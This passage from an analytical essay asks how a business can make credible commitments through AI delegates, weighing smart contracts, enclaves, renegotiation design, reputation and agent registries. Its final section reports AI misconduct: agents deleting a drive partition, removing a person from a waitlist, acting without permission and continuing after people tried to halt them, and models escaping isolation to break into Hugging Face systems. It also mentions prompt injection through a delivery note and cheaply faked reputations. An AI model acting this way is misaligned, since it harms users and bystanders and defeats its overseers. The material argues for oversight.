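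Developers have a good reason to keep such a key, since without one they can't fix mistakes in code that holds other people's money. But a contract whose key belongs to the furniture maker gives the metalworks no more assurance than a promise. Splitting control among several key holders helps if the furniture maker can't persuade enough of them to approve a change.

A compulsory delay can help even if the furniture maker holds the key alone. Suppose the contract publishes every change 60 days before applying it, including any change to the delay itself. The metalworks checks for pending changes on the day the lorry leaves in mid-March. If it finds none, the current rules will last until mid-May, a month after the payment date, so the furniture maker can no longer change them in time to affect the payment.

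The money inside the contract may also have an administrator. Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, can block an address from moving its coins. An escrow contract could therefore be unable to release its USDC even if no one can change the contract's rules.

Some developers give up their keys altogether. Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that mixes users' deposits so that outsiders cannot trace them. Its developers had irreversibly given up control of the main contracts by the time the US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that these unchangeable contracts were not property that the Treasury could block under the statute it had relied on, because nobody could own them or keep others from using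 them.

The ruling supports the claim that code can be out of everyone's reach, including its authors' and the government's. However, it interprets only one sanctions statute and doesn't give firms a way to escape their debts. It also shows that parties to a contract nobody can alter give up the ability to correct mistakes. A furniture maker that mistyped its refund address, for example, would lose the money permanently.

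### An enclave where two delegates negotiate

Unlike a blockchain, an enclave (a protected area of a processor) can hold a whole delegate. In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose putting both sides' delegates in one enclave. Their name for the arrangement combines "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) with "AI".

Their example is an inventor who needs an investor. The investor won't pay without seeing the idea, but could then use it for free, so the inventor discloses nothing and no deal takes place. In an NDAI, the inventor's delegate shows the idea to the investor's delegate inside the enclave, and the two bargain over a price. The investor sets a maximum price beforehand, which limits the damage if its delegate makes a mistake. If both delegates accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either delegate leaves, or an agreed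 time limit runs out, the enclave deletes everything.

In the model, the two sides split the gain from trade equally. Suppose the idea is worth €1 million with the investor's backing and €400,000 without it. The gain is €600,000, so the inventor receives €700,000 and the investor keeps €300,000.

Under the NDAI, both sides perform at the same moment, so neither has to keep a delegate running unchanged for weeks. An investor that switches the machine off during the talks doesn't get the idea and owes nothing, just as if it had never entered. The method suits goods that can be stored on a computer, such as designs, data and software, but not physical goods such as steel brackets.

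This protection also depends on the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to steal it. If *p* is the chance of catching each conspirator and *C* is the penalty, they calculate that this protects secrets worth up to *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)*C*/(1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, relying on one provider protects a secret worth up to 0.43 times the penalty, and requiring three conspirators raises this to about 5.7 times. But with a 1 per cent chance, requiring three protects only a secret worth less than a tenth of the penalty. Someone who attacks a processor in a private workshop, as researchers have done cheaply since 2025, may well face a chance of detection closer to 1 per cent.

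Schlegel and Sun use the same hardware to let a delegate promise to forget. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and lets others see that the person has taken it. People have no such pill, and an ordinary computer could keep a hidden copy. But an enclave can delete what a delegate has learned and prove that it runs code that does so. A buyer's delegate could then inspect information and forget it if the buyer decides not to pay.

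This would help the metalworks with a promise that courts can hardly enforce. Suppose it wants to show the furniture maker's delegate a secret cutting method so that the delegate can judge the quality of the work. If the enclave deletes the method afterwards, the delegate has nothing to leak, even if the furniture maker reinstructs it. However, Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from enclaves by observing memory access and timing, and deleting the method would not undo an earlier leak.

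The three arrangements leave different people with some control:

| Where the decision sits | Who could still change it | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral firm | The firm and its staff | The firm, a court, or the developer of a rented model |
| Smart contract | Anyone with an administrator key | The issuer of the digital money, or operators that hold back the confirmation |
| Shared enclave | Anyone who can break the hardware | Either delegate, or whoever can switch off the machine |

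### A contract that makes renegotiation expensive

Locking the code does not help if everyone who must consent to unlocking it later agrees to do so. Economists have long treated such renegotiation as a limit on what contracts can achieve, and courts won't enforce a clause that forbids it. In a New York case from 1919, Judge Cardozo wrote that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." In *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) propose a contract that allows renegotiation but makes it too expensive to be worthwhile.

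The argument starts from a standard problem in which a firm hires an engineer and can't see how hard she works. The chance of a good result is 75 per cent if she works hard and 25 per cent if she doesn't. To make hard work worth her while, the firm has to pay her 182 after a good result and 82 after a bad one, which costs it 157 on average. She dislikes risk, and for her a rise by half exactly balances a cut by a third. Once she has done the work, a fixed wage of 149 would suit her just as well and save the firm 8, so the firm will offer it. But if she expects that offer, she has no reason to work hard.

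In the new contract, the engineer privately reports whether the firm has made such an offer. If she reports none, the original terms apply. If she reports one, a coin toss whose result only she sees determines whether her pay under the original contract goes up by half or down by a third. She then decides whether to accept the firm's offer.

If the coin goes against her, she will accept any fixed wage above 99. If it goes her way, she will turn that wage down and keep the improved contract, which costs the firm 236 on average. The cheapest such offer therefore costs about 168. For her to accept whatever the coin showed, the firm would have to offer at least 224. Both amounts are more than 157, so the firm makes no offer, the contract never tosses the coin, and the engineer works hard.

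The method works only if the firm cannot see the report or the coin, or it could adjust its offer to them, but someone must be able to check both before the contract pays out. Attar and colleagues solve this with a smart contract. The engineer posts an encrypted message to it, which she can't alter and must reveal at the end. They provide working code for Ethereum. In an earlier version, *Mediated Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) called the arrangement a mediated mechanism and argued that the law already protects a person's right to seek advice before signing new terms, which gives the engineer time to make her report.

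This is an elegant answer to the argument that renegotiation destroys commitments, but it does not bind the owner of an AI delegate. The engineer can punish the firm only because the firm needs her consent, and the furniture maker doesn't need its delegate's consent. Attar and colleagues note that the method does not generally carry over to cases where one party can withdraw the contract alone. The method is more promising where a human third party has to agree to the change, such as an escrow company whose staff the furniture maker might try to win over, but nobody appears to have analyzed that case.

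### Facts that the code cannot observe

A smart contract can check a balance on its own network, but it can't detect whether a lorry has arrived. Someone has to report the delivery, and whoever has that job controls the payment. If it is the furniture maker, the firm can stay silent and collect the refund. If it is the metalworks, the firm can claim the money without shipping anything. The firms could ask the haulier to report instead, but the furniture maker would still gain up to €20,000 from a false report, probably more than the haulier earns from the trip. Sun and colleagues likewise point out that commitment devices in general can work perfectly and still act on false inputs.

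Supporters of escrow reply that the firms can make lying harder. They could require reports from two of three sources (the haulier, a warehouse sensor and an independent inspector), so a cheat would have to corrupt two of them. Or the contract could pay automatically unless the furniture maker objects within a week, in which case an arbitrator decides. Most deals would then need no report. These measures make the promise more credible, but the metalworks must again trust people as well as code.

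Another objection is that fixed rules sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose a strike delays the lorry and the brackets arrive on 20 April. The contract has already returned the money, so the metalworks gets 0 and the furniture maker gets 5, although nobody meant to cheat. An honest furniture maker would pay anyway, but the metalworks was using the contract to avoid depending on the furniture maker's honesty. Conversely, if the rule ignores quality, the metalworks could collect the full price for cracked brackets.

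The arrangement can survive occasional errors. If the contract wrongly refunds the furniture maker once in twenty deliveries, the metalworks can still expect 2.85 from shipping, compared with 1 from ordinary work. Even on the thin-margin deal, where payment is worth only 1.25, the metalworks can tolerate one wrongful refund in five. An arbitrator could correct many of the errors. This would again give a person the power to stop the payment, but the firms can limit the arbitrator to either paying the metalworks or refunding the furniture maker.

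### Whether the counterpart can read the program

Locked code reassures the metalworks only if the metalworks can predict what the code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models make such predictions. They gave the models 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly about 88 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, the model still scored 84 per cent. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

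The usefulness of 88 per cent accuracy depends on how common honest programs are. Suppose a model is equally good at recognising payers and cheats, and only 200 out of 1,000 programs pay. It will correctly identify 176 payers and mistake 96 cheats for payers. The programs it labels as payers will therefore pay 65 per cent of the time, which is enough for the original deal but not for the thin-margin one. The test programs also came from a public research library, and a firm that wanted to deceive its supplier would write code that was harder to read.

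In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on Kimi K2, an open-weights model, write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches, and between matches each agent could study the other's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their score displaced both other types.

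The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first match and later relied more on how the opponent had played. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repeated dealings between agents that can keep changing their code than about a single order under a locked program.

A delegate that runs on a language model is harder to read than any of these programs, and its instructions are in ordinary prose. Glass (2026) studied such instructions in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. In the game, one player reads the other's written strategy, then decides whether to split a sum equally or keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and applied the deciding player's. Glass entered nine strategies and paired each with every other, and with itself, in both roles.

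The strategy of sharing only with those who would share in return won with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, judged the same 81 encounters and agreed with the first judge on 79 and 78 of them, respectively. These results were much better than those of an earlier tournament in which programs received each other's source code. According to Glass, the top three programs in that tournament ignored the code and played at random.

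These results show that different models can agree on what a short, clear document requires. But the game has immutability built in. As Glass points out, no player can deviate unobserved, because the judge works out each decision from the document. The furniture maker's delegate has no such judge. Also, when two strategies each share only if the other would, the text is consistent with either both players sharing or both taking. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than to the strategies. A counterpart that relies on such a document therefore also relies on whoever chooses the model that interprets it.

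Full access may not be necessary, though. Duclaux and colleagues gave eight formal programs only partial information about which opponent they faced. Each program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with under full information. Better information raised the highest level of cooperation that an equilibrium could support, and simulated populations also cooperated more. This held for every level of caution the researchers tried, apart from narrow ranges where the programs had very little information. With full information, every simulated population of these programs ended in complete cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because they worry that AI systems meant to check each other's work will collude instead. None of the programs was a language model, and the results depend on which programs the researchers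 included.

The best reply to the problem of legibility is that the furniture maker wants the metalworks to understand its program, so it can write ten plain lines of code that release payment on delivery, and the metalworks can refuse anything more complicated. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents already work similarly, in that a language model writes a program that then plays the game. A delegate could negotiate the price and delivery date, write the agreed terms into a short program and place it in escrow with the money. The furniture maker could then revoke the delegate at any time, because the delegate would have no further part in the payment.

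This works for a price and a date, but not for promises that are also too vague for a court to enforce, such as a promise to be fair if steel prices rise. The furniture maker would have to put the language model itself in escrow to secure such a promise, and the metalworks would again have to judge the character of a model it cannot read.

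## Relying on reputation

Expecting to trade again can give firms a reason to keep even a promise that is too vague for a court or an escrow program to enforce. If the furniture maker treats the metalworks badly, the metalworks can refuse the next order. Defenders of reputation conclude that revocability does little harm between such firms. The furniture maker can still change its delegate on the day the brackets arrive, but it would lose more in later orders than it saves on this one.

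On this view the sceptic is mostly right, because the metalworks relies on the furniture maker's interest in future business and not on the maker's delegate.

### The repeated delivery game

Suppose the firms play the delivery game repeatedly, with one order per round. The metalworks delivers until the furniture maker misses a payment, then never delivers again. The furniture maker values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now. This discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. A firm that doesn't mind waiting, but sees a 20 per cent chance that each order is the last, has a *δ* of 0.8.

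Keeping the money brings the furniture maker 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. Those losses are worth 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + 2*δ*³ and so on, which adds up to 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Paying is at least as good as cheating if this sum is at least 2, which means *δ* must be at least 1/2. A firm that thinks the trade has an even chance of continuing after each order therefore has just enough reason to pay.

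The result depends on nobody knowing which order will be the last. If both firms knew, the furniture maker would keep the money for that order, so the metalworks wouldn't deliver it. The furniture maker would then have no future trade to lose by keeping the money for the second-to-last order, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order.

For reputation to deter a breach, other suppliers must also hear about it and believe what they hear. If another metalworks that hasn't heard about the breach takes over after one round, the furniture maker loses only 2*δ*, which is always less than the 2 it gained.

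Now let *a* be the chance that suppliers trace a breach to the furniture maker and stop dealing with it. The expected loss is *a* times as large, so the furniture maker pays only if *δ* is at least 1/(1 + *a*). It needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 if suppliers trace half of all breaches, and about 0.91 if they trace one in ten.

### Blaming a malfunction

The metalworks always knows who owes it money, but it can't tell why the money hasn't arrived. The furniture maker can say that its delegate malfunctioned, which does sometimes happen. If suppliers accept this excuse half the time, *a* is 0.5 even though everyone knows who failed to pay.

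Suppliers that refuse every excuse will also cut off honest firms. If an honest delegate fails once in 50 orders, this will happen after 50 orders on average. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), a study of cooperation among strangers online, nevertheless argues that a community has to punish honest mistakes, because otherwise people would misbehave and claim to have made one.

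Suppliers can apply a milder rule to unpaid invoices, forgiving late payment but punishing non-payment. A malfunction can explain why the money is late, but not why the furniture maker still hasn't paid a week after the metalworks pointed it out. The excuse is more useful to a cheat when nobody can undo the harm. If the delegate has sent the metalworks' confidential drawings to a competitor, the furniture maker can blame a malfunction, and it has nothing to return that would show its good faith.

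### Whose reputation is at stake

A reputation deters revocation only if whoever decides to revoke also loses the later trade. Suppliers could keep a record under any of four names, and they don't all pass this test:

| Name on the record | Who loses trade after a breach | What the principal can change under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | The principal | The model, the instructions or the whole delegate |
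| The developer | The developer and its other customers | The instructions, or the choice of developer |
| The model version | Every firm that uses the version | The instructions, the tools and the final say over payments |
| The individual delegate | The principal, until it sets up another delegate | The model and the instructions, if the account stays the same |

Reputation works best when it attaches to the principal's own name, because the furniture maker who keeps the money also loses the orders. A developer has reason to stop its models from cheating on their own initiative, but it doesn't decide whether the furniture maker blocks a transfer. If ten firms rent the same model and suppliers know only that one of them cheated, the suppliers could stop dealing with all ten, which would punish the culprit but lose them nine honest customers. If they dropped one firm at random, *a* would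 be 1/10.

A model version can build up a long record quickly because many firms use it. If it has paid a thousand invoices out of a thousand, it probably pays when its users don't intervene. That record is only weak evidence of how its replacement will behave, since retraining can alter the behaviour that earned it, and it doesn't show whether this particular furniture maker will intervene.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much replacing an agent's model matters. The tester runs the original agent several times to see how much its behaviour varies, then changes the model and keeps the agent's external state. A difference counts as "identity drift" only if it is larger than the original agent's ordinary variation. Another comparison runs the same model with and without the external state. If behaviour consistently depends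 on the model instead of the stored state, the state isn't what preserves the agent's identity. The metalworks could run this kind of test on a successor to the delegate it knew, but it would need access to both.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines the agent differently, as a lasting combination of identity, memory and executable code that can move from one model to another. This definition is sensible for tracking unfinished work, because the successor inherits the memory of the unpaid invoice. But the paper also accepts that the model still shapes how the agent behaves. A metalworks that checks only whether the new delegate is the old one's successor learns that it knows about the debt, but still has to find out whether it is disposed to pay.

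Many delegates have no separate identity under which to build a track record. Only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat AI agents as separate identities, according to a figure that Otsuka and colleagues cite. The rest let agents use shared access keys or human staff's credentials.

### Starting again under a new name

Reputation also may not work if the furniture maker can escape a bad one by changing its name. Suppose suppliers refuse to deal with any new name for a set number of rounds. A firm that cheats and changes its name gains 2, gets 1 instead of 3 in each round it waits, and then trades normally again. If it waits one round, it loses 2*δ*, which is less than the 2 it gained if it discounts the future at all, so reputation never deters it. If it waits two rounds, it loses 2*δ* + 2*δ*², which is at least 2 only if *δ* is about 0.62 or more.

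| Rounds before suppliers accept a new name | Discount factor needed if they trace every breach | If they trace half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never enough | Never enough |
| 2 | 0.62 | Never enough |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Never accepted | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Suppliers can't make only cheats wait, because a cheat with a new name looks just like an honest newcomer. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. They can see the full history of each other's identifier, but anyone can take a new identifier for free, and a few players make mistakes. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population no other arrangement does substantially better. If players stay for ten rounds on average, the dues take away about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would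 bring.

A more trusting rule would welcome newcomers unless somebody had misbehaved in the previous round. This works in theory, but in a large market somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so newcomers would still nearly always face suspicion.

Online traders came up with dues for newcomers without any theory. Friedman and Resnick report that when people swapped cards for the game Magic, the trader without an established reputation had to send his card first. New sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices. Similarly, a new furniture maker could pay the metalworks a surcharge on its first order. This wastes less than making the furniture maker wait, because the metalworks receives the surcharge, whereas both firms lose when they don't trade.

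Suppose suppliers accept a new name at once but charge a fee for it. Cheating gains a firm 2 now, and it pays the fee one round later, so the fee must be at least 2/*δ* to deter cheating, or 2.22 if *δ* is 0.9. An honest firm that needs only one order would then end with 0.78, less than the 1 it gets without a deal, and would stay away. A dishonest firm that needs only one order would pay the fee, not pay for the brackets and end with 2.78. Friedman and Resnick find a similar problem when people differ in wealth, where a fee often keeps out some poorer players and still fails to deter the richest from cheating.

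Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks each person's real identity and issues at most one identifier per person for a given market. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the identifier without learning which one the person received. Traders can then stay anonymous but can't start again under a new identifier, and anyone without one looks suspicious. The principal of an AI delegate could use one to keep its name private. For companies, however, the intermediary would have to identify the owners, because one person can set up many companies.

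### Buying a good name

A principal can also buy a clean record from somebody else. Friedman and Resnick summarise a model by Tadelis (1999) in which more skilled firms sell their names to less skilled ones. Customers then learn less from a good name, though it doesn't become worthless.

They also cite a later model, Tadelis (2000), in which sales of names do some good. A furniture maker that plans to close after this order has no future trade to lose, so it would normally keep the money. But if newcomers have to pay a fee of 2.22, one of them might pay that much for an established name instead. At a discount factor of 0.9, the chance to sell the name in the next round is worth 2 today, which equals the gain from cheating. The prospect of a sale can therefore replace future orders as a reason not to cheat.

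This works only if the sale is secret. If suppliers knew that the name had been sold, they would treat the buyer as a newcomer, and nobody would pay for the name. Suppliers therefore benefit from secret sales while the old owner is still trading, and bear the risk once the new owner takes over. An AI delegate makes such a sale easier to hide, because the buyer can take over the account, the stored correspondence and the delegate itself. The metalworks may then notice no change in how the firm writes or negotiates.

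### What agent IDs and registries record

Developers and standards bodies are building several kinds of ID for AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish IDs for the model, for the configured agent, for the process running on a particular machine, and for the authority delegated by a person or firm. A hash of the weights or the system prompt would reveal a change to either. The ID of a running process might not, because it authenticates "the container and not the content". The ID for delegated authority is the most useful for reputation because it leads back to the principal, but Otsuka and colleagues find no deployed standard for checking a chain in which one agent passes its authority to another.

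The largest public experiment with agent reputations runs on Ethereum and related blockchains. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries that any agent could join without a central operator's permission. The first gives each agent an identity, the second collects feedback from its clients, and the third is for independent checks of its work, including hardware attestations. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the protocol went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, but found no working version of the third registry on the main networks as of mid-May.

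These registries don't reliably record a change of model or instructions. In a later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, an agent's registration file holds its name, description, picture and service addresses, and has no field for the model or system prompt. The owner could mention the model in the description or add it as optional data, but nobody checks this. The blockchain logs a change to the file's address. If the file is on an ordinary website, however, the owner can edit it without leaving a trace on the blockchain. The furniture maker could therefore replace its delegate's model and keep every rating.

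It could also sell the ratings. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the feedback belongs to the token. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that people would be rating prompts that "don't guarantee the same outcome when purchased or traded". A registry could address this by tying each rating to an attested model and marking every transfer, but then each update would reset the record.

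So far, the ratings themselves mean little. Xiong and colleagues examined more than 170,000 registered agents on three networks and found that only 3 to 15 per cent, depending on the network, had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Owners can't rate an agent from the address that owns it, but they can open other addresses. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers as apparently belonging to coordinated groups of fake accounts. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was about five and a half cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a further finding from this research, that more than 98 per cent of feedback records include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task.

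OB-David's smaller analysis of Ethereum alone, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, supports the same conclusion. It counted 34,019 agents by 9 June 2026, of which 95 per cent had no recorded clients, and agents rarely rated other agents. Readers replied that much of the real activity may take place off the blockchain, and OB-David agreed that high fees on Ethereum probably hide some of it. These findings also come from the first months of a new system. They show how cheaply people can fake a record when names cost almost nothing, but they are weaker evidence about markets where a company has to register under its legal name.

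### How language models respond to a record

Reputation also works only if the other side treats firms with good records better. If the metalworks leaves that decision to its own delegate, the delegate has to respond to the record. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this and compared reputation with three other ways of supporting cooperation.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. They played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, a "traveler's dilemma" in which each of two players gains by slightly undercutting the other, and a trust game. The trust game resembles the delivery game, except that both players choose at the same time. Each model was told to maximise its own points, and together they made more than 50,000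 decisions.

In the repetition trials, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. In the reputation trials, players changed partners every round and could see what each new partner had done recently. In one version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. For mediation, the models proposed and voted on a mediator that would act for anyone who delegated the decision to it. For contracts, they proposed and voted on payments that depended on what each player did.

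| Mechanism | Share of the gain from full cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with partners' own history | 32% |
| Repetition with the same player | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove this for the fuller version of reputation, if play is likely enough to continue. The trials' 80 per cent chance of continuing was high enough, as it would be in the delivery game. Nobody could take a new name or fake a record. But the models gave little credit for good behaviour. In the reputation trials, they cooperated less with players that had cooperated in the last round than with players that had no history. They did punish defection, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against players that had just defected.

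These results favour contracts over reputation, but CoopEval enforced its contracts automatically, so nobody had to sue and no principal could override a payment. The trials also matched players at random, whereas in business a good reputation often helps by attracting customers who have a choice. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of a player's record.

Comparing repetition with reputation is more useful here, because neither needs enforcement. Models cooperated almost twice as much with a partner they would probably meet again as with a stranger whose recent history they could read. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-performing models became more common, repetition achieved 99 per cent of the possible gain, about the same as mediation and contracts. They couldn't run this simulation for reputation. A furniture maker that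 wants AI-run suppliers to trust it may therefore do better to buy regularly from a few of them than to build up a high public score.

### When one order is much larger than the rest

How a firm handles small orders may reveal little about how it will handle a large one. Leskelä raises this objection to relying on reputation when advanced AI systems bargain with one another. If the stakes rise over time, most systems would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. When systems compete to expand, high stakes also shorten the time over which reputation matters, because a system that can eliminate its rivals no longer needs their trust.

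In the delivery game, a record of paying for ordinary orders doesn't show that the furniture maker will pay for a much larger one. Suppose it places an order *s* times the usual size and expects ordinary orders afterwards. It gains 2*s* by cheating and loses 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so it pays only if its discount factor *δ* is at least *s*/(1 + *s*). For an order nine times the usual size, *δ* must be at least 0.9. Years of payments for ordinary orders show only that *δ* is at least 1/2 or that the furniture maker has some scruples, so the metalworks can't tell whether *δ* is 0.6 or 0.95.

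A good reputation can attract the order that makes cheating worthwhile. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as a kind of capital. A better and longer record attracts more business, so its owner has more to lose from cheating but can also take more of other people's money. The owner can cash in the whole record once and start again from a weaker position. *AgentValve* adds that a reputation score does not limit how much a buyer risks. An AI agent that pays any seller with a score above 90 might send €100 or €100,000.

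One reply to Leskelä is that rising stakes are safe as long as they keep rising. If orders grow by 10 per cent a round, the future trade grows too, and the furniture maker needs a discount factor of only 0.45. The risk comes from an exceptionally large order with no similar order after it. The metalworks can often recognise such an order and split it up. If it delivers an order 20 times the usual size in 20 parts, and waits for payment after each, the furniture maker never stands to gain more than 2 by cheating.

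If the metalworks can't deliver the goods in parts, it can ask for a bond that covers only the excess. On an order 20 times the usual size, the furniture maker would gain 40 by not paying. At a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth 18 to it, so the expected loss from the bond has to make up the other 22. Gatta and colleagues also add stakes that an agent forfeits for misconduct, but they point out that a larger stake makes honest business more expensive and can change how much effort the agent makes.

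These replies apply to large orders between firms that will both still exist afterwards. They don't address Leskelä's extreme case, in which one side can use the deal to put the other out of business. Future trade is then worth nothing to the cheat, so a bond would have to cover the whole gain from cheating.

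## The case for keeping delegates revocable

The remedies so far either stop the furniture maker from changing its delegate or penalize it for doing so. A more cautious view is that a principal should never give up the power to stop or correct an AI delegate, even if keeping that power loses it deals. In the delivery game, a furniture maker that keeps this power ends with 1 instead of 3 if nothing else backs its promise.

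### What can go wrong with a locked delegate

A delegate may misread its mandate. Chan and colleagues mention an agent that misunderstands its user and commits money to a project the user doesn't support. The furniture maker's delegate might read "secure brackets for the spring range" as an instruction to buy a year's supply. Some mistakes are more destructive. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of agent failures, describes how Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear one project's cache and deleted the user's entire drive partition.

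The other side may also manipulate the delegate. The metalworks could hide an instruction in a delivery note, an attack that often worked in Nguyen and Husain's simulation. If the furniture maker can't revoke its delegate, it can't stop the delegate from following that instruction.

How much this matters depends on what the delegate controls. Suppose that on each order a locked delegate has a chance *e* of doing something the furniture maker would have stopped, at a cost of *L*. Locking the delegate is then worth 3 − *eL*, compared with 1 for no deal, so the lock is worthwhile if *eL* is below 2. If *e* is one in a thousand, the furniture maker should prefer to lose the order only if *L* exceeds 2,000 units, or €20 million. A delegate that can spend only the price of the brackets can't do that much damage, but one with access to all the firm's accounts and machines might.

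This calculation leaves out harm to other people. In another case from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an agent testing what it could do with a booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When the user asked it to undo this, it couldn't restore the member's place.

### Two halts at OpenAI in 2026

A principal can test its delegate before locking it, but tests miss some failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that earlier evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It used the failures to write new tests, worked to reduce the model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission, and added monitoring that covers whole tasks, then restored limited access. If OpenAI had locked the model after the first round of tests,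 it could not have made these corrections.

The other, more serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own servers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted an unreleased prototype that was involved.

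OpenAI could have stepped in earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The power to stop an agent helps only if the people who hold it recognise when to use it. The stop also has to work, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes agents that kept acting while people tried to halt them.

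These incidents are good evidence that developers need to be able to halt their agents. But neither involved a trading partner waiting for payment, so they don't show that a principal also needs to be able to keep the money.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

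High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment, assessing people's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. They also include AI in some regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices. A delegate that only buys brackets would normally fall outside both groups, but one that also chose which job applicants to interview would probably be high-risk.

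These duties do not apply yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

A firm covered by Article 14 would find it hard to promise that nobody will overrule its delegate. But the article doesn't release anyone from a debt. The firm could halt the delegate and still have a clerk pay the invoice.

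### Agents that nobody can alter

Some developers want to give up control of their agents. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) studied "self-sovereign" agents, which hold their own cryptographic keys and run on blockchains or in enclaves so that nobody, including their creators, can interfere with them. TEE_HEE was an early attempt to build one. The study drew on 60-to-90-minute interviews with eight people who had experience of deploying such agents, and on eight recorded talks and panels from a 2025 Ethereum summit. The interviewees included developers at cloud, gaming and risk-research organisations, the founder of an infrastructure network, a manager at a decentralised-finance company and an academic.

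The main motive was trust. One developer said that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do". Another said people trust these agents with assets because no human holds the keys and could sell everything off. A third asked how else depositors could know that nobody would hijack the agent. The metalworks has much the same worry about the furniture maker.

The interviewees also had serious fears about these agents. One compared the risk to "putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database". Another described how attackers spammed an agent's Twitter feed with messages about a token until the agent believed it owned the token. Nobody had a settled answer on who would be liable for an agent's actions. One developer thought his team was legally responsible for its agent because the team could still decide whether to keep it running.

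Hu and colleagues argue that nobody can easily stop an agent in an enclave unless its developers built in a kill switch, but that the public must then once again trust whoever holds the switch. One project tried to avoid this by having the server automatically stop any agent whose market value falls for two weeks, though anyone able to drive down the agent's market value could trigger the shutdown. Full independence also seems rare in practice, since one interviewee said that most agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data feeds or access to outside services.

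The sample was small, and the researchers found many interviewees through personal networks. Most of the interviewees build or deploy agents, so the study is better evidence of what builders hope for than of what would persuade a supplier to ship.

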